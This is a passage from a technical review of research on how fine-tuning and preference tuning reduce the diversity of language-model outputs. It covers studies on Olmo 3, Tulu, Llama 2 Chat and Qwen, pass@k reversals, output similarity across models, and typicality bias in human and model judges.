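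The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike, both in wording and in embedding distance. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, also rated them higher. Its summaries of different posts were only slightly more alike. The two models did not differ meaningfully on another measure, which checks whether sentences in one output imply or contradict sentences in another.

Kirk and colleagues did not sort the summaries into good and bad, so some of the lost variety may have been errors. The closest thing they had to a control was best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. GPT-4 rated these summaries above the RLHF model's, and across posts they were at least as varied as the SFT model's in both wording and embeddings. Selecting good outputs therefore doesn't explain the RLHF model's small loss of variety across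 posts. The researchers did not report the same comparison for multiple summaries of a single post, where the loss was much larger.

A stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, lowered quality as expected but also lowered per-prompt diversity. Some of the loss of diversity must therefore have come from how training proceeded rather than from the objective.

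### Valid programs became more alike

Shypula and colleagues added a test of quality. They compared Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to versions tuned by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Most of the tuned versions came from Tulu, a collection of openly released models. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks, under three styles of prompt, and also wrote stories for 100 prompts. The researchers ran each program to check whether it was valid and had a language model rate the stories.

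The table compares preference-tuned models with SFT models on the programming tasks. Each figure is an effect size, the difference between the average scores measured in standard deviations. A negative figure means the preference-tuned models were less varied.

| Kind of variety | All programs | Valid programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | −1.86 | −1.39 |
| Meaning (what the programs compute) | +0.77 | −1.31 |
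| Structure of the code | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Wording | −0.83 | −0.05 |

In the first column, the figure for meaning is effective semantic diversity, the score that combines validity with variety. It rose while embedding distance fell. Among valid programs alone, both measures fell. An invented example shows how these seemingly contradictory results can all be true.

| | SFT model | Preference-tuned model |
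|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that are valid | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mean embedding distance, all programs | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Chance that two programs are both valid and differ in meaning | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Chance that two valid programs differ in meaning | 0.80 | 0.60 |

This example assumes an average embedding distance of 0.20 between valid programs before preference tuning and 0.15 after it, 0.60 between invalid programs, and 0.45 between a valid program and an invalid one. The tuned model writes fewer invalid programs, so the average distance across all programs falls. The combined score rises from 0.5² × 0.8 = 0.20 to 0.8² × 0.6 ≈ 0.38 because two random programs are much more likely to both be valid, even though repeats are more common among the valid programs.

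The tuned models in the study therefore lost both errors and good variety. The last two rows of the results suggest that these losses affected different kinds of diversity. Among valid programs, the differences in diversity of wording and code structure were small and not statistically significant, so most of the apparent loss there probably came from invalid programs. Diversity of meaning was still lower among valid programs. The effect sizes can't be used to calculate exactly how much of the lost diversity was error, because the standard deviation may differ between the two columns.

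The evidence on reinforcement learning alone is consistent but limited. Only nine comparisons matched an SFT model with a reinforcement-learning model from the same family, using three model pairs and three prompt styles. The p-value of 0.004 for diversity of meaning among valid programs is the smallest the test can give with nine comparisons, so all nine must have differed in the same direction. However, the comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same few models.

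The rise in effective diversity is less certain than the fall in diversity among valid programs, because it is unclear which of the two scoring rules described earlier was used to calculate it. Under the main-text rule, both models in the invented example would score 0.70.

Shypula and colleagues found that, for stories, preference tuning raised quality by 2.36 standard deviations over SFT and effective diversity by 1.54, but lowered diversity measured without regard to quality by 2.39. They did not repeat the comparison among good stories alone, so their study does not show whether those became more alike.

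### Following one model through its training

The Tulu comparisons either start after SFT or skip over it. Karouzos and colleagues measured each stage separately, in 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The Think and Instruct branches both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Six other versions, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty.

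| Change in mean pairwise distance, as a share of the base model's | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Both full branches ended with about a third of the base model's variety, although they lost it at different stages. Instruct's SFT began from the Think model after SFT, so the two results are not independent. There were also large swings on individual tasks that the averages don't show. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO restored variety equal to 21% of the base model's in the Instruct branch, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

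RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety when it starts from the base model, because most of these models had hardly improved, and a model that has changed little will keep most of its variety. The base model answered 56% of GSM8K problems correctly at the first attempt, and the RL-Zero models answered between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think.

After longer training with a programming reward, one RL-Zero model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. The mean distance over all its outputs also rose, from 0.411 to 0.439, but among correct programs it was only 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model. Correct programs therefore seem to have become less diverse, even though the overall distance rose. The comparison is rough because the base model produced few correct programs.

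### Correct answers lost variety on every task

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning reduced the distance between outputs, both for all outputs and for correct ones only. They report that 83% of the reduction persisted among correct outputs on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as word limits. The figure was 57% to 64% on mathematics. On the programming benchmarks, it was 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. They conclude that fine-tuning both removes errors and narrows the range of correct outputs, in proportions that depend on the task.

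These percentages are not true shares, and some don't match the study's own average distances. The table gives recalculated values for the final Instruct model.

| Task | Distance, all outputs | Distance, correct outputs | Reported ratio | Recalculated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 83% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 57–64% | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 57–64% | 70% |
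| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 57–64% | 60% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | under 10% | 10% |

The column for correct outputs is the most informative. Variety among correct answers fell on all six tasks, by 26% on HumanEval and by 40% to 70% on the other five. The largest fall was on MBPP, where the reported ratio makes the loss of variety look fairly minor.

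The result on MBPP also holds with an encoder designed for code, under which the distance among correct programs fell from 0.310 to 0.118 for Instruct and to 0.130 for Think. Structural diversity fell less. A measure based on the shared parts of the programs' syntax dropped by 25% for Instruct and 36% for Think.

The share of the total fall that this narrowing explains depends on whether it is counted first or last. On GSM8K, the base model was right about 52% of the time and Instruct 80%. If these averages apply roughly equally to every problem, narrowing explains 18% to 34% of the fall when counted first and 42% to 52% when counted last. Both ranges suggest that much of the lost diversity was error, but not all of it.

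The results for IFEval and HumanEval need more caution. An answer passes IFEval if it meets the stated constraints, so a dull or muddled essay of the right length counts as correct. The filter therefore removes few poor answers, and some of the apparent narrowing may be the loss of bad content. On HumanEval, the base model's figure for correct programs comes from at most 23 problems, and the study lists the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another. The low ratio on HumanEval is still believable, since Instruct succeeded 81% of the time and must have removed many errors.

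Memorized answers are another possible cause of similarity. Runs of 13 words shared between the tests and the fine-tuning data covered up to 30% of the text in HumanEval and 15% in geometry, but at most 1.3% in MBPP and 0.2% in GSM8K. Copied test questions therefore can't explain much of the narrowing on MBPP and GSM8K.

Among correct answers on GSM8K, the Vendi score was 1.7 for the base model and 1.3 for Think. A fairer comparison would probably show a larger drop in diversity, because keeping only correct answers excludes the base model's hardest problems and leaves it with smaller batches of answers.

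Think writes out its reasoning first, and the researchers embedded only its final answers, so similar answers could have come from different methods. But Instruct answers without a separate reasoning section, and its correct answers also became more alike.

### Wrong answers became alike too

On MBPP, most of the fall in diversity came from wrong programs becoming more like one another and more like the correct ones, rather than from error removal or narrowing. Instruct still got 62% of its programs wrong, compared with 81% for the base model, so at least 62% of its pairs included a wrong program. The published averages imply that the mean distance in such pairs fell from about 0.30 for the base model to about 0.07 for Instruct.

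Some of this may be due to format, because a tuned model lays out all its answers, right or wrong, in much the same way. Whatever the cause, a researcher who subtracts narrowing from the total fall in diversity and calls the rest "quality control" will count these errors as removed when the model still makes them.

Karouzos and colleagues also found that making the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning increased errors but didn't restore the base model's variety. On GSM8K, the final model's accuracy dropped from 93% to 75%, but its mean distance barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052. On geometry, its accuracy dropped from 51% to 20% and its mean distance fell.

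The researchers say that suppressing the reasoning restored diversity on no task, but their figures for summaries contradict this. On Reddit posts, the mean distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The summaries also got much worse. A language-model judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time on Reddit posts, down from 38%, and 50% of the time on news articles, down from 98%. Poor outputs therefore probably account for much of the extra variety in the summaries.

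### Stories with more varied words and less varied content

In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, the tuned models' stories were more alike in meaning than the base model's but used a wider range of phrases. The stories' mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for the final Think model, and the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Over the same training, a length-adjusted count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The Instruct model changed in almost the same way. Shypula and colleagues also found that preference tuning made the wording of stories more varied.

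The base model's low score for varied wording may reflect poor quality. Base models can repeat themselves, especially when sampling favours probable words, and repeated phrases lower the score. The base model scored 0.36 at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 0.23 at the 0.6 used in the study, which fits this explanation. If so, the rise in varied wording came partly from removing an error.

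It is harder to tell how much of the lost variety in content was error, because no test sorted the stories into good and bad. The 63% fall in distance could reflect the loss of many incoherent stories as well as good ones. A language-model judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's 97% of the time, so quality rose by that standard. The RL-Zero models kept all the base model's variety, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

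Model size may also matter, and Olmo 3 is at the small end of the range. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. It measured how much features of a story, such as its location, varied between samples. Larger tuned models wrote less varied stories, except that Llama 3's variety stayed roughly constant across sizes when it was asked for several stories at once.

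Results from 7-billion-parameter models may therefore understate how similar larger models' stories are to one another. Shypula and colleagues found that larger tuned models had somewhat higher effective diversity on stories, but this score rises with quality as well as variety.

### Does voting show that a model has lost variety?

Repeated sampling is a more practical test of variety because it shows whether extra attempts help. In majority voting, a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer wins. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to its near-identical correct answers.

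That explanation is too simple. Think was already right 93% of the time, so voting could have added at most 7 percentage points. Voting also ignores the variety of correct solutions, since ten different proofs that the answer is 42 count the same as ten copies of one proof. Voting helps when a model is right fairly often on a problem and its errors are spread across several answers. If a model is right 40% of the time on every problem, and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, voting will usually pick the right answer. If it is always right on 40% of the problems and always gives the same wrong answer on the rest, its accuracy stays at 40% with voting.

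Two models with about the same accuracy make a better comparison. On algebra, one RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time, so they had about the same room to improve. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for Think. The RL-Zero model solved 79% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, and Think solved 68%. This is good evidence that Think had lost some useful variation. The main weakness of the comparison is that Think wasn't trained to answer without reasoning.

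Voting lowers accuracy on questions where a model's most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of Think from 8.6% to 6.9% and that of the base model from 10.0% to 8.6%. Tuning also reduced the share of questions on which a model gave at least one true answer in 16 attempts, from 28.5% for the base model to less than 20% for both Instruct and Think.

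### Correct solutions that disappear

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, can show that a model has lost more than errors. If a model succeeds on a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Discarding errors while keeping the relative frequencies of the good outputs the same can't lower p, so it can't lower pass@k for any problem or any k. If pass@k falls after fine-tuning, some correct solutions have therefore become rarer.

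Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After tuning, the rates are 95% and 0.1%. The average chance that a single answer is correct (pass@1) rises from 26% to 48%, but the average chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct (pass@256) falls from almost 100% to 61%. The base model is therefore better for someone who can test hundreds of answers to each problem.

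Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards, on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

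Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the original's, but its pass@k improved only slightly and stayed below the original's. The Olmo 3 results come from a single temperature, and this finding suggests that sampling more randomly might restore some of the tuned models' distance scores without restoring the lost solutions.

The same study found that a model can solve more problems after learning from a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Think's SFT was also this kind of training. The final Think model's outputs were much more alike than the base model's, but it solved 60% of the geometry problems within 16 attempts, compared with 50% for the base model. So the embedding distance between a model's outputs can fall a lot without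 the model solving fewer problems.

Critics have questioned whether the base models' extra solutions were real. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that a model given enough attempts will eventually hit a numerical answer by chance. A model that guesses among 100 equally likely numbers has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. The paper proposes counting a problem as solved only if a minimum share of the attempts is correct. That makes sense for judging reliability, but a high minimum would also hide the loss of a correct solution that was already rare before fine-tuning.

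*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. On the usual measure, which checks only the answer, it also found that a 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version. But many of the base model's correct answers came from flawed reasoning, and the stricter measure excluded them. The trained model still showed no improvement under the stricter measure on Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had reported their nine-point gap.

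Lucky guesses can't fully explain the reversal, because Yue and colleagues also found it on programming problems, where guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems from the original model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. The original model's rare solutions were therefore mostly genuine. But it led by only one problem in this hand-checked sample, which does not confirm the size of the gaps in pass@k.

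In a 2026 reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept that solutions disappear but attribute the loss to overtraining. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Error removal can't explain that fall, because the error rate hardly changed. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of a model losing correct solutions for almost no gain in quality.

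They attribute this to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. The model attempts each problem eight times per pass. If one attempt succeeds, the model will very probably solve that problem within 256 attempts, so further training on it can add almost nothing to pass@256 but can still shift probability towards the model's most common solutions.

Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. On difficult tests, it then solved a larger share of problems within 256 attempts (pass@256) than the base model did. After ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. The total can therefore fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, contrary to the claim by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning adds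 no new ability.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to other models, since both studies relied mainly on the Qwen2.5 family. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, notes that even spurious rewards improve Qwen2.5's results, and that test problems in the training data may have distorted some comparisons. The Olmo 3 results at 16 attempts are mixed. Instruct solved more geometry problems than its base model, 63% against 50%. On MBPP, Instruct succeeded more often in a single attempt, 38% of the time against 24%, but solved slightly fewer problems within 16 attempts, 53.2% against 54.0%.

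## What is lost when there is no single correct answer?

Requests for a metaphor or a piece of advice have many good answers, so losing variety could matter more for them than for arithmetic. But the strongest argument that tuning reduces variety only slightly comes from these requests.

### Five short answers or one long one

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, which its developers had tuned to act as an assistant. Each model answered 434 short questions on contested subjects, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, and 50 open-ended ones, such as who the greatest woman in history is. Each model answered every question five times. The researchers measured how similar two answers were by dividing the number of word stems found in both by the number found in either. GPT-4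 rated how helpful each answer was, from 1 to 5.

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Contested questions: similarity between answers | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Contested questions: helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.78 |
| Open-ended questions: similarity between answers | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Open-ended questions: helpfulness | 3.08 | 4.94 |

The Chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long as the base model's on the contested questions and nearly four times as long on the open-ended ones. Longer answers to the same question may share more words, but length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the contested questions were a quarter as long as the Chat model's and even more alike, at 0.45.

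Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content that the Chat model had lost. For each open-ended question, they compared one Chat answer with five base-model answers, and GPT-4 judged how much of each base answer the Chat answer covered. Base answers with material missing from the Chat answer usually had low helpfulness ratings, and the helpful base answers mostly repeated what the Chat answer included. A simple count of shared words showed the same pattern.

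The base model gave few good answers, so tuning had few to remove. The researchers therefore repeated the test after showing the base model a few example conversations, which raised its helpfulness on the open-ended questions from 3.08 to 4.34. The better answers overlapped more with the Chat model's, as one would expect if tuning had kept most of the useful material.

On the contested questions, GPT-4 also sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The Chat model mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently across the five samples.

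The Chat model gained what *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls Overton pluralism. A set of answers has this property if it contains every potentially reasonable answer within the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable. A single answer can also have it by combining the whole set. Lake and colleagues contrast this with distributional pluralism, by which they mean variety across separate samples.

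Suppose a base model answers a contested question with three versions of "yes" and two of "no", and a tuned model gives five answers that each present both views. If "yes" and "no" count as completely different, and answers that give the same view count as identical, the mean pairwise distance falls from 0.6 to 0. The variety that was spread across the base model's answers is now inside each of the tuned model's answers, so a reader who asks once sees both views instead of one. It would be misleading to call the whole fall narrowing, because no good view has disappeared, but it isn't error removal either.

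The coverage test is more likely to miss rare answers than common ones. If the base model gives a good answer once in a hundred attempts, five attempts have only a 5% chance of including it. Lake and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes rare answers even rarer. They acknowledge that their comparison can't detect views missing from the base model. The result also depends on GPT-4 recognizing an unusual answer as helpful, which is a serious weakness if judges favour familiar ones.

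### Can one balanced answer replace a range?

For someone with a single question, a balanced answer is often better than a one-sided answer chosen at random. But a balanced answer may present only two views when there are more reasonable ones. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, tested small models on social situations, each with at least five reference perspectives. When the prompt did not explicitly ask for several perspectives, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers averaged a coverage score of 16.6. An explicit request raised the score to 27.2, and reinforcement learning that rewarded coverage raised it to 46.7.

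So ordinary tuning does not guarantee broad coverage, at least in small models. Most of the reference perspectives were machine-written, though people reviewed them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that any such list depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. It recommends checking coverage against views people actually hold.

A balanced answer also loses the proportion of people who hold each view. If 80% of a population would say "yes" and 20% "no", a model that always answers "both" gives neither group's answer. Researchers who use such a model to simulate survey respondents would get the same reply from every simulated person.

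Instruction-tuned models may be able to describe the correct proportions of answers without being able to sample in those proportions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should have been equally likely. More than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the most likely option led by more than 14 on the natural-log scale, or odds of over 1.2 million to one. Doubling the temperature would halve that lead but still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

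In creative writing, combining answers often defeats the purpose, because a person who asks for a metaphor usually wants one developed image. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, 132 of the 750 responses to "Write a metaphor about time" listed several metaphors, and most of these came from five of the fifteen models. The effective number of different comparisons was 6.2 across all the responses but 1.9 among the 617 that gave a single metaphor, so much of the variety came from the responses that listed several. Of the single-metaphor responses, 85% used a river.

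*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) argues that if people's values differ, uniform outputs are inevitably biased toward one part of the range. A balanced answer reduces this bias by including several positions. The strongest objection to relying on balanced answers is that every reader still gets the same selection of arguments in much the same order, so any view the answer omits is missing for all of them.

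### How similar are the answers of different models?

*Artificial Hivemind* provides the most evidence that models give similar responses to open-ended requests. It collected 26,070 such requests from real chatbot conversations. Its main experiment used 100 of them and drew 50 responses to each from every model. The paper reports detailed results for 25 models.

When a single model answered the same request several times, the average cosine similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models on average. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

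Answers to the same request share a topic, so they can be very similar even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues used the original responses to compare such answers, such as one that described time as a river and another that described it as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Responses to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, so comparing against them makes 0.8 look more unusual than it is.

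In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The models repeat ideas, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

*Artificial Hivemind* doesn't compare the models' responses with people's. Rivers are one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a group of human writers might favour them too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. *Artificial Hivemind* also tested finished models without their base versions, so it can't show how much of the similarity came from tuning.

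### Comparing models with people

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) provides a human comparison for three tasks: thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a rope, naming words with unrelated meanings, and writing fan fiction set in the world of Harry Potter.

Yang and colleagues measured coverage as the share of human responses whose surrounding sphere contains a model response. This is similar to the measure Naeem and colleagues used for images, except that Yang and colleagues made all the spheres the same size. As a benchmark, they also computed the coverage of a second human sample that was the same size as the model's.

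| Task, at a temperature of 1.0 | Share of model responses inside a human sphere | Coverage by models | Coverage by other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 0.917 | 0.495 | 0.889 |
| Unrelated words | 0.969 | 0.552 | 0.894 |
| Fan fiction | 0.959 | 0.534 | 0.885 |

These are averages for five tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Nearly all of their responses resembled something a person had written, but they covered only 56% to 62% as much of the human range as a second group of people did. The larger models had no consistent advantage. When the outputs of several models were combined, each added model increased coverage by less, and the combined pool still covered less than a single human sample.

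The models fell furthest behind on unusual human responses. In fan fiction, the passages they covered tended to have familiar characters, settings and dialogue. The passages they missed more often had characters from outside the Harry Potter books, or fragmentary prose. A crossover story can be as good as any other, so its absence looks like a loss. Fragmentary prose might be a deliberate style or bad writing. The human responses were not filtered for quality, so some of the missing coverage may be no loss.

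*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more or less diverse than the human text they should match, depending on the model and dataset. It also found that supervised fine-tuning could move diversity towards the human level from either direction.

### Do simulated people think differently?

Yang and colleagues' models had all been tuned, so their results don't isolate the effect of tuning. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) comes closer to isolating it by comparing five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In most pairs, both models had gone through instruction fine-tuning, but only one had also gone through preference tuning.

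The study tested whether a model can imitate a population whose members have different concepts. It simulated individuals by raising the temperature or by changing the text before the question, for example by describing a person's age, home town and job. In one task, 150 simulated people each named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, and did so twice. The score was meant to capture how much more the answers differed between people than between one person's two attempts.

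People scored 15.82, and every model scored lower. Preference tuning reduced the score by about 0.5, according to a statistical estimate. That is small compared with the gap between models and people, so most of the shortfall probably has other causes. The researchers excluded two models that often failed to name a valid colour, which left only three complete pairs.

The printed formula for the colour score has another problem, because it adds up absolute differences person by person. If two colours are equally popular, a population in which each person always chooses their own favourite gets the same score as one in which everyone picks at random each time. The score can therefore count random variation as a difference between people.

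The second task handles noise better. It used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method then estimated the probability that the answers came from people with more than one concept of a finch. For real people, the probability of multiple concepts averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Preference tuning lowered the models' probability by about 0.08.

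Simulated people disagreed with each other at least as often as real people did, but their answers seldom formed distinct groups, so their variety was mostly noise. Preference tuning reduced what little structured variety there was. Error removal does not easily explain this, because random mistakes should not form consistent groups. The pair of Gemma models was an exception to the general pattern, and all the models were small by current standards.

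### Do judges mark down unusual answers?

When there is no single correct answer, people or reward models have to decide which outputs are poor. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that these decisions suffer from typicality bias, a preference for familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to trust statements that are easy to process.

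*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether people find the more typical of two answers more helpful when both are rated equally correct. It uses 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a collection of model answers that people rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair respond to the same prompt. The paper measures typicality as an answer's average log-probability per token under a large base model.

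People were more likely to rate an answer as more helpful than another when it was more typical. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in typicality raised the odds by 42% with one base model and 47% with another. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above it raised the probability by 17 to 19 percentage points.

This is good evidence that raters favour conventional wording, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong to do so. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote on chatbot answers, likewise notes that the influence of style is difficult to separate from what users really prefer on open-ended prompts. The HelpSteer test also measures the wording of a whole answer, so it provides little evidence about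 how raters judge an unusual idea in plain language.

Zhang and colleagues support their claim with four preference datasets, in which base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability 52% to 62% of the time. This evidence is weaker because they didn't match the paired answers for correctness, so the preferred answers might be more probable because they are better.

Even a modest bias can have a large effect after training. Suppose the reward for an output y is its true quality plus a log p0(y), where p0 is the starting model and a is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best penalized model gives

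`p*(y) ∝ p0(y)^(1 + a/b) × exp( true quality / b )`

Here b is the strength of the KL penalty. The last factor is the same for equally good outputs, so training raises their starting odds to the power 1 + a/b. In the four-output example from the second section, A and C have the same reward, but A is three times as common. An unbiased judge would leave the odds at 3 to 1. If a and b are both 0.1, the odds become 9 to 1. If b is 0.01, they become about 177,000 to 1, and the model almost never produces C.

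The size of the effect in real training is unknown. The HelpSteer estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the measured bias can't be used directly in the formula. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the claim in *Verbalized Sampling* that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse. SFT also reduces variety, even though it uses no reward that could be biased.

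However, more data would not solve the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that raters' bias is part of what they prefer, so even a perfect estimate of their preferences would preserve the bias.

Because of the same bias, quality filters remove good but unusual answers as if they were errors, especially when the threshold is strict. Suppose unusual answers are as good as familiar ones, but a judge scores them half a standard deviation lower on average. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that accepts half of the familiar answers accepts 31% of the unusual ones. A stricter threshold that accepts only the top tenth of familiar answers accepts 3.7% of the unusual ones.

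Repeated filtering makes the loss worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated a model that learns from its own outputs after a filter selects those close to a limited reference set. When each round's data replaced the old data, the smallest group of samples vanished in runs with 100 or 300 samples and nearly vanished with 500. When the old data stayed in the training set, the group shrank but survived.

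Typicality bias also weakens the reassuring result of Lake and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to judge which of the missing base-model answers were helpful. If GPT-4 favors conventional answers, it may have judged some helpful but unusual answers unhelpful, and the test would then have undercounted what was lost. The story ratings that Shypula and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues obtained from language models may have the same bias.

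### When raters disagree

Averaging many ratings reduces random error, but it can also hide real differences in taste. Suppose 30% of readers give a strange story 5 out of 5 and the rest give it 2, for an average of 2.9. A filter with a threshold of 3 would remove that story and keep a bland one that everyone rates 3.5, even though 30% of readers prefer the strange one.

Such disagreement is common on open-ended requests. For *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 people rated each of 750 responses, and 25 compared each of 500 pairs. Raters often disagreed about which response was better, and for some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly across the options. Most preference datasets have only a few ratings per item, too few to distinguish a divisive answer from a mediocre one.

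The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language-model judges. The scores correlated much less with the human ratings when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. The researchers conclude that current judges handle equally good alternatives badly.

Part of that fall is unavoidable. If all the responses in a set have nearly the same average rating, there is little difference to predict, and even an unbiased judge's scores will correlate weakly with the ratings. The result suggests that small score differences between good answers carry little information, though it doesn't show that judges are biased against particular responses. Preference tuning with a weak penalty can turn those small score differences into large differences in probability.

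### Which differences count?

Even a perfect judge of quality could not settle whether two good answers differ in a way that matters. Jain and colleagues sorted requests into eight types and defined a meaningful difference for each. They tested these definitions with 22 people and 105 pairs of responses from GPT-4o. Half of the people judged whether a user would find the two responses meaningfully different, and the other half judged the pairs using the definition for that type of request. The majority verdicts of the two groups had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions mostly match people's own sense of what counts as a meaningful difference.

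Language models given the same definitions also agreed closely with people, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. The language models' advantage over embedding distance depended on the request.

| Type of request | Embedding distance | Language models with definitions |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.43 | 1.00 |
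| Encyclopedia question | 0.79 | 0.76–0.87 |
| Creative writing | 0.79 | 0.67–0.87 |
| Advice or opinion | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Embeddings did worst on requests where variety is a defect, and about as well as the language models on creative writing. With only 15 pairs of each type, the smaller differences mean little. But embedding scores seem most misleading when a study averages over different types of request. On questions with one correct answer, general methods for increasing variety produced two different answers on average, and a single diversity score would count the wrong answer as a gain.

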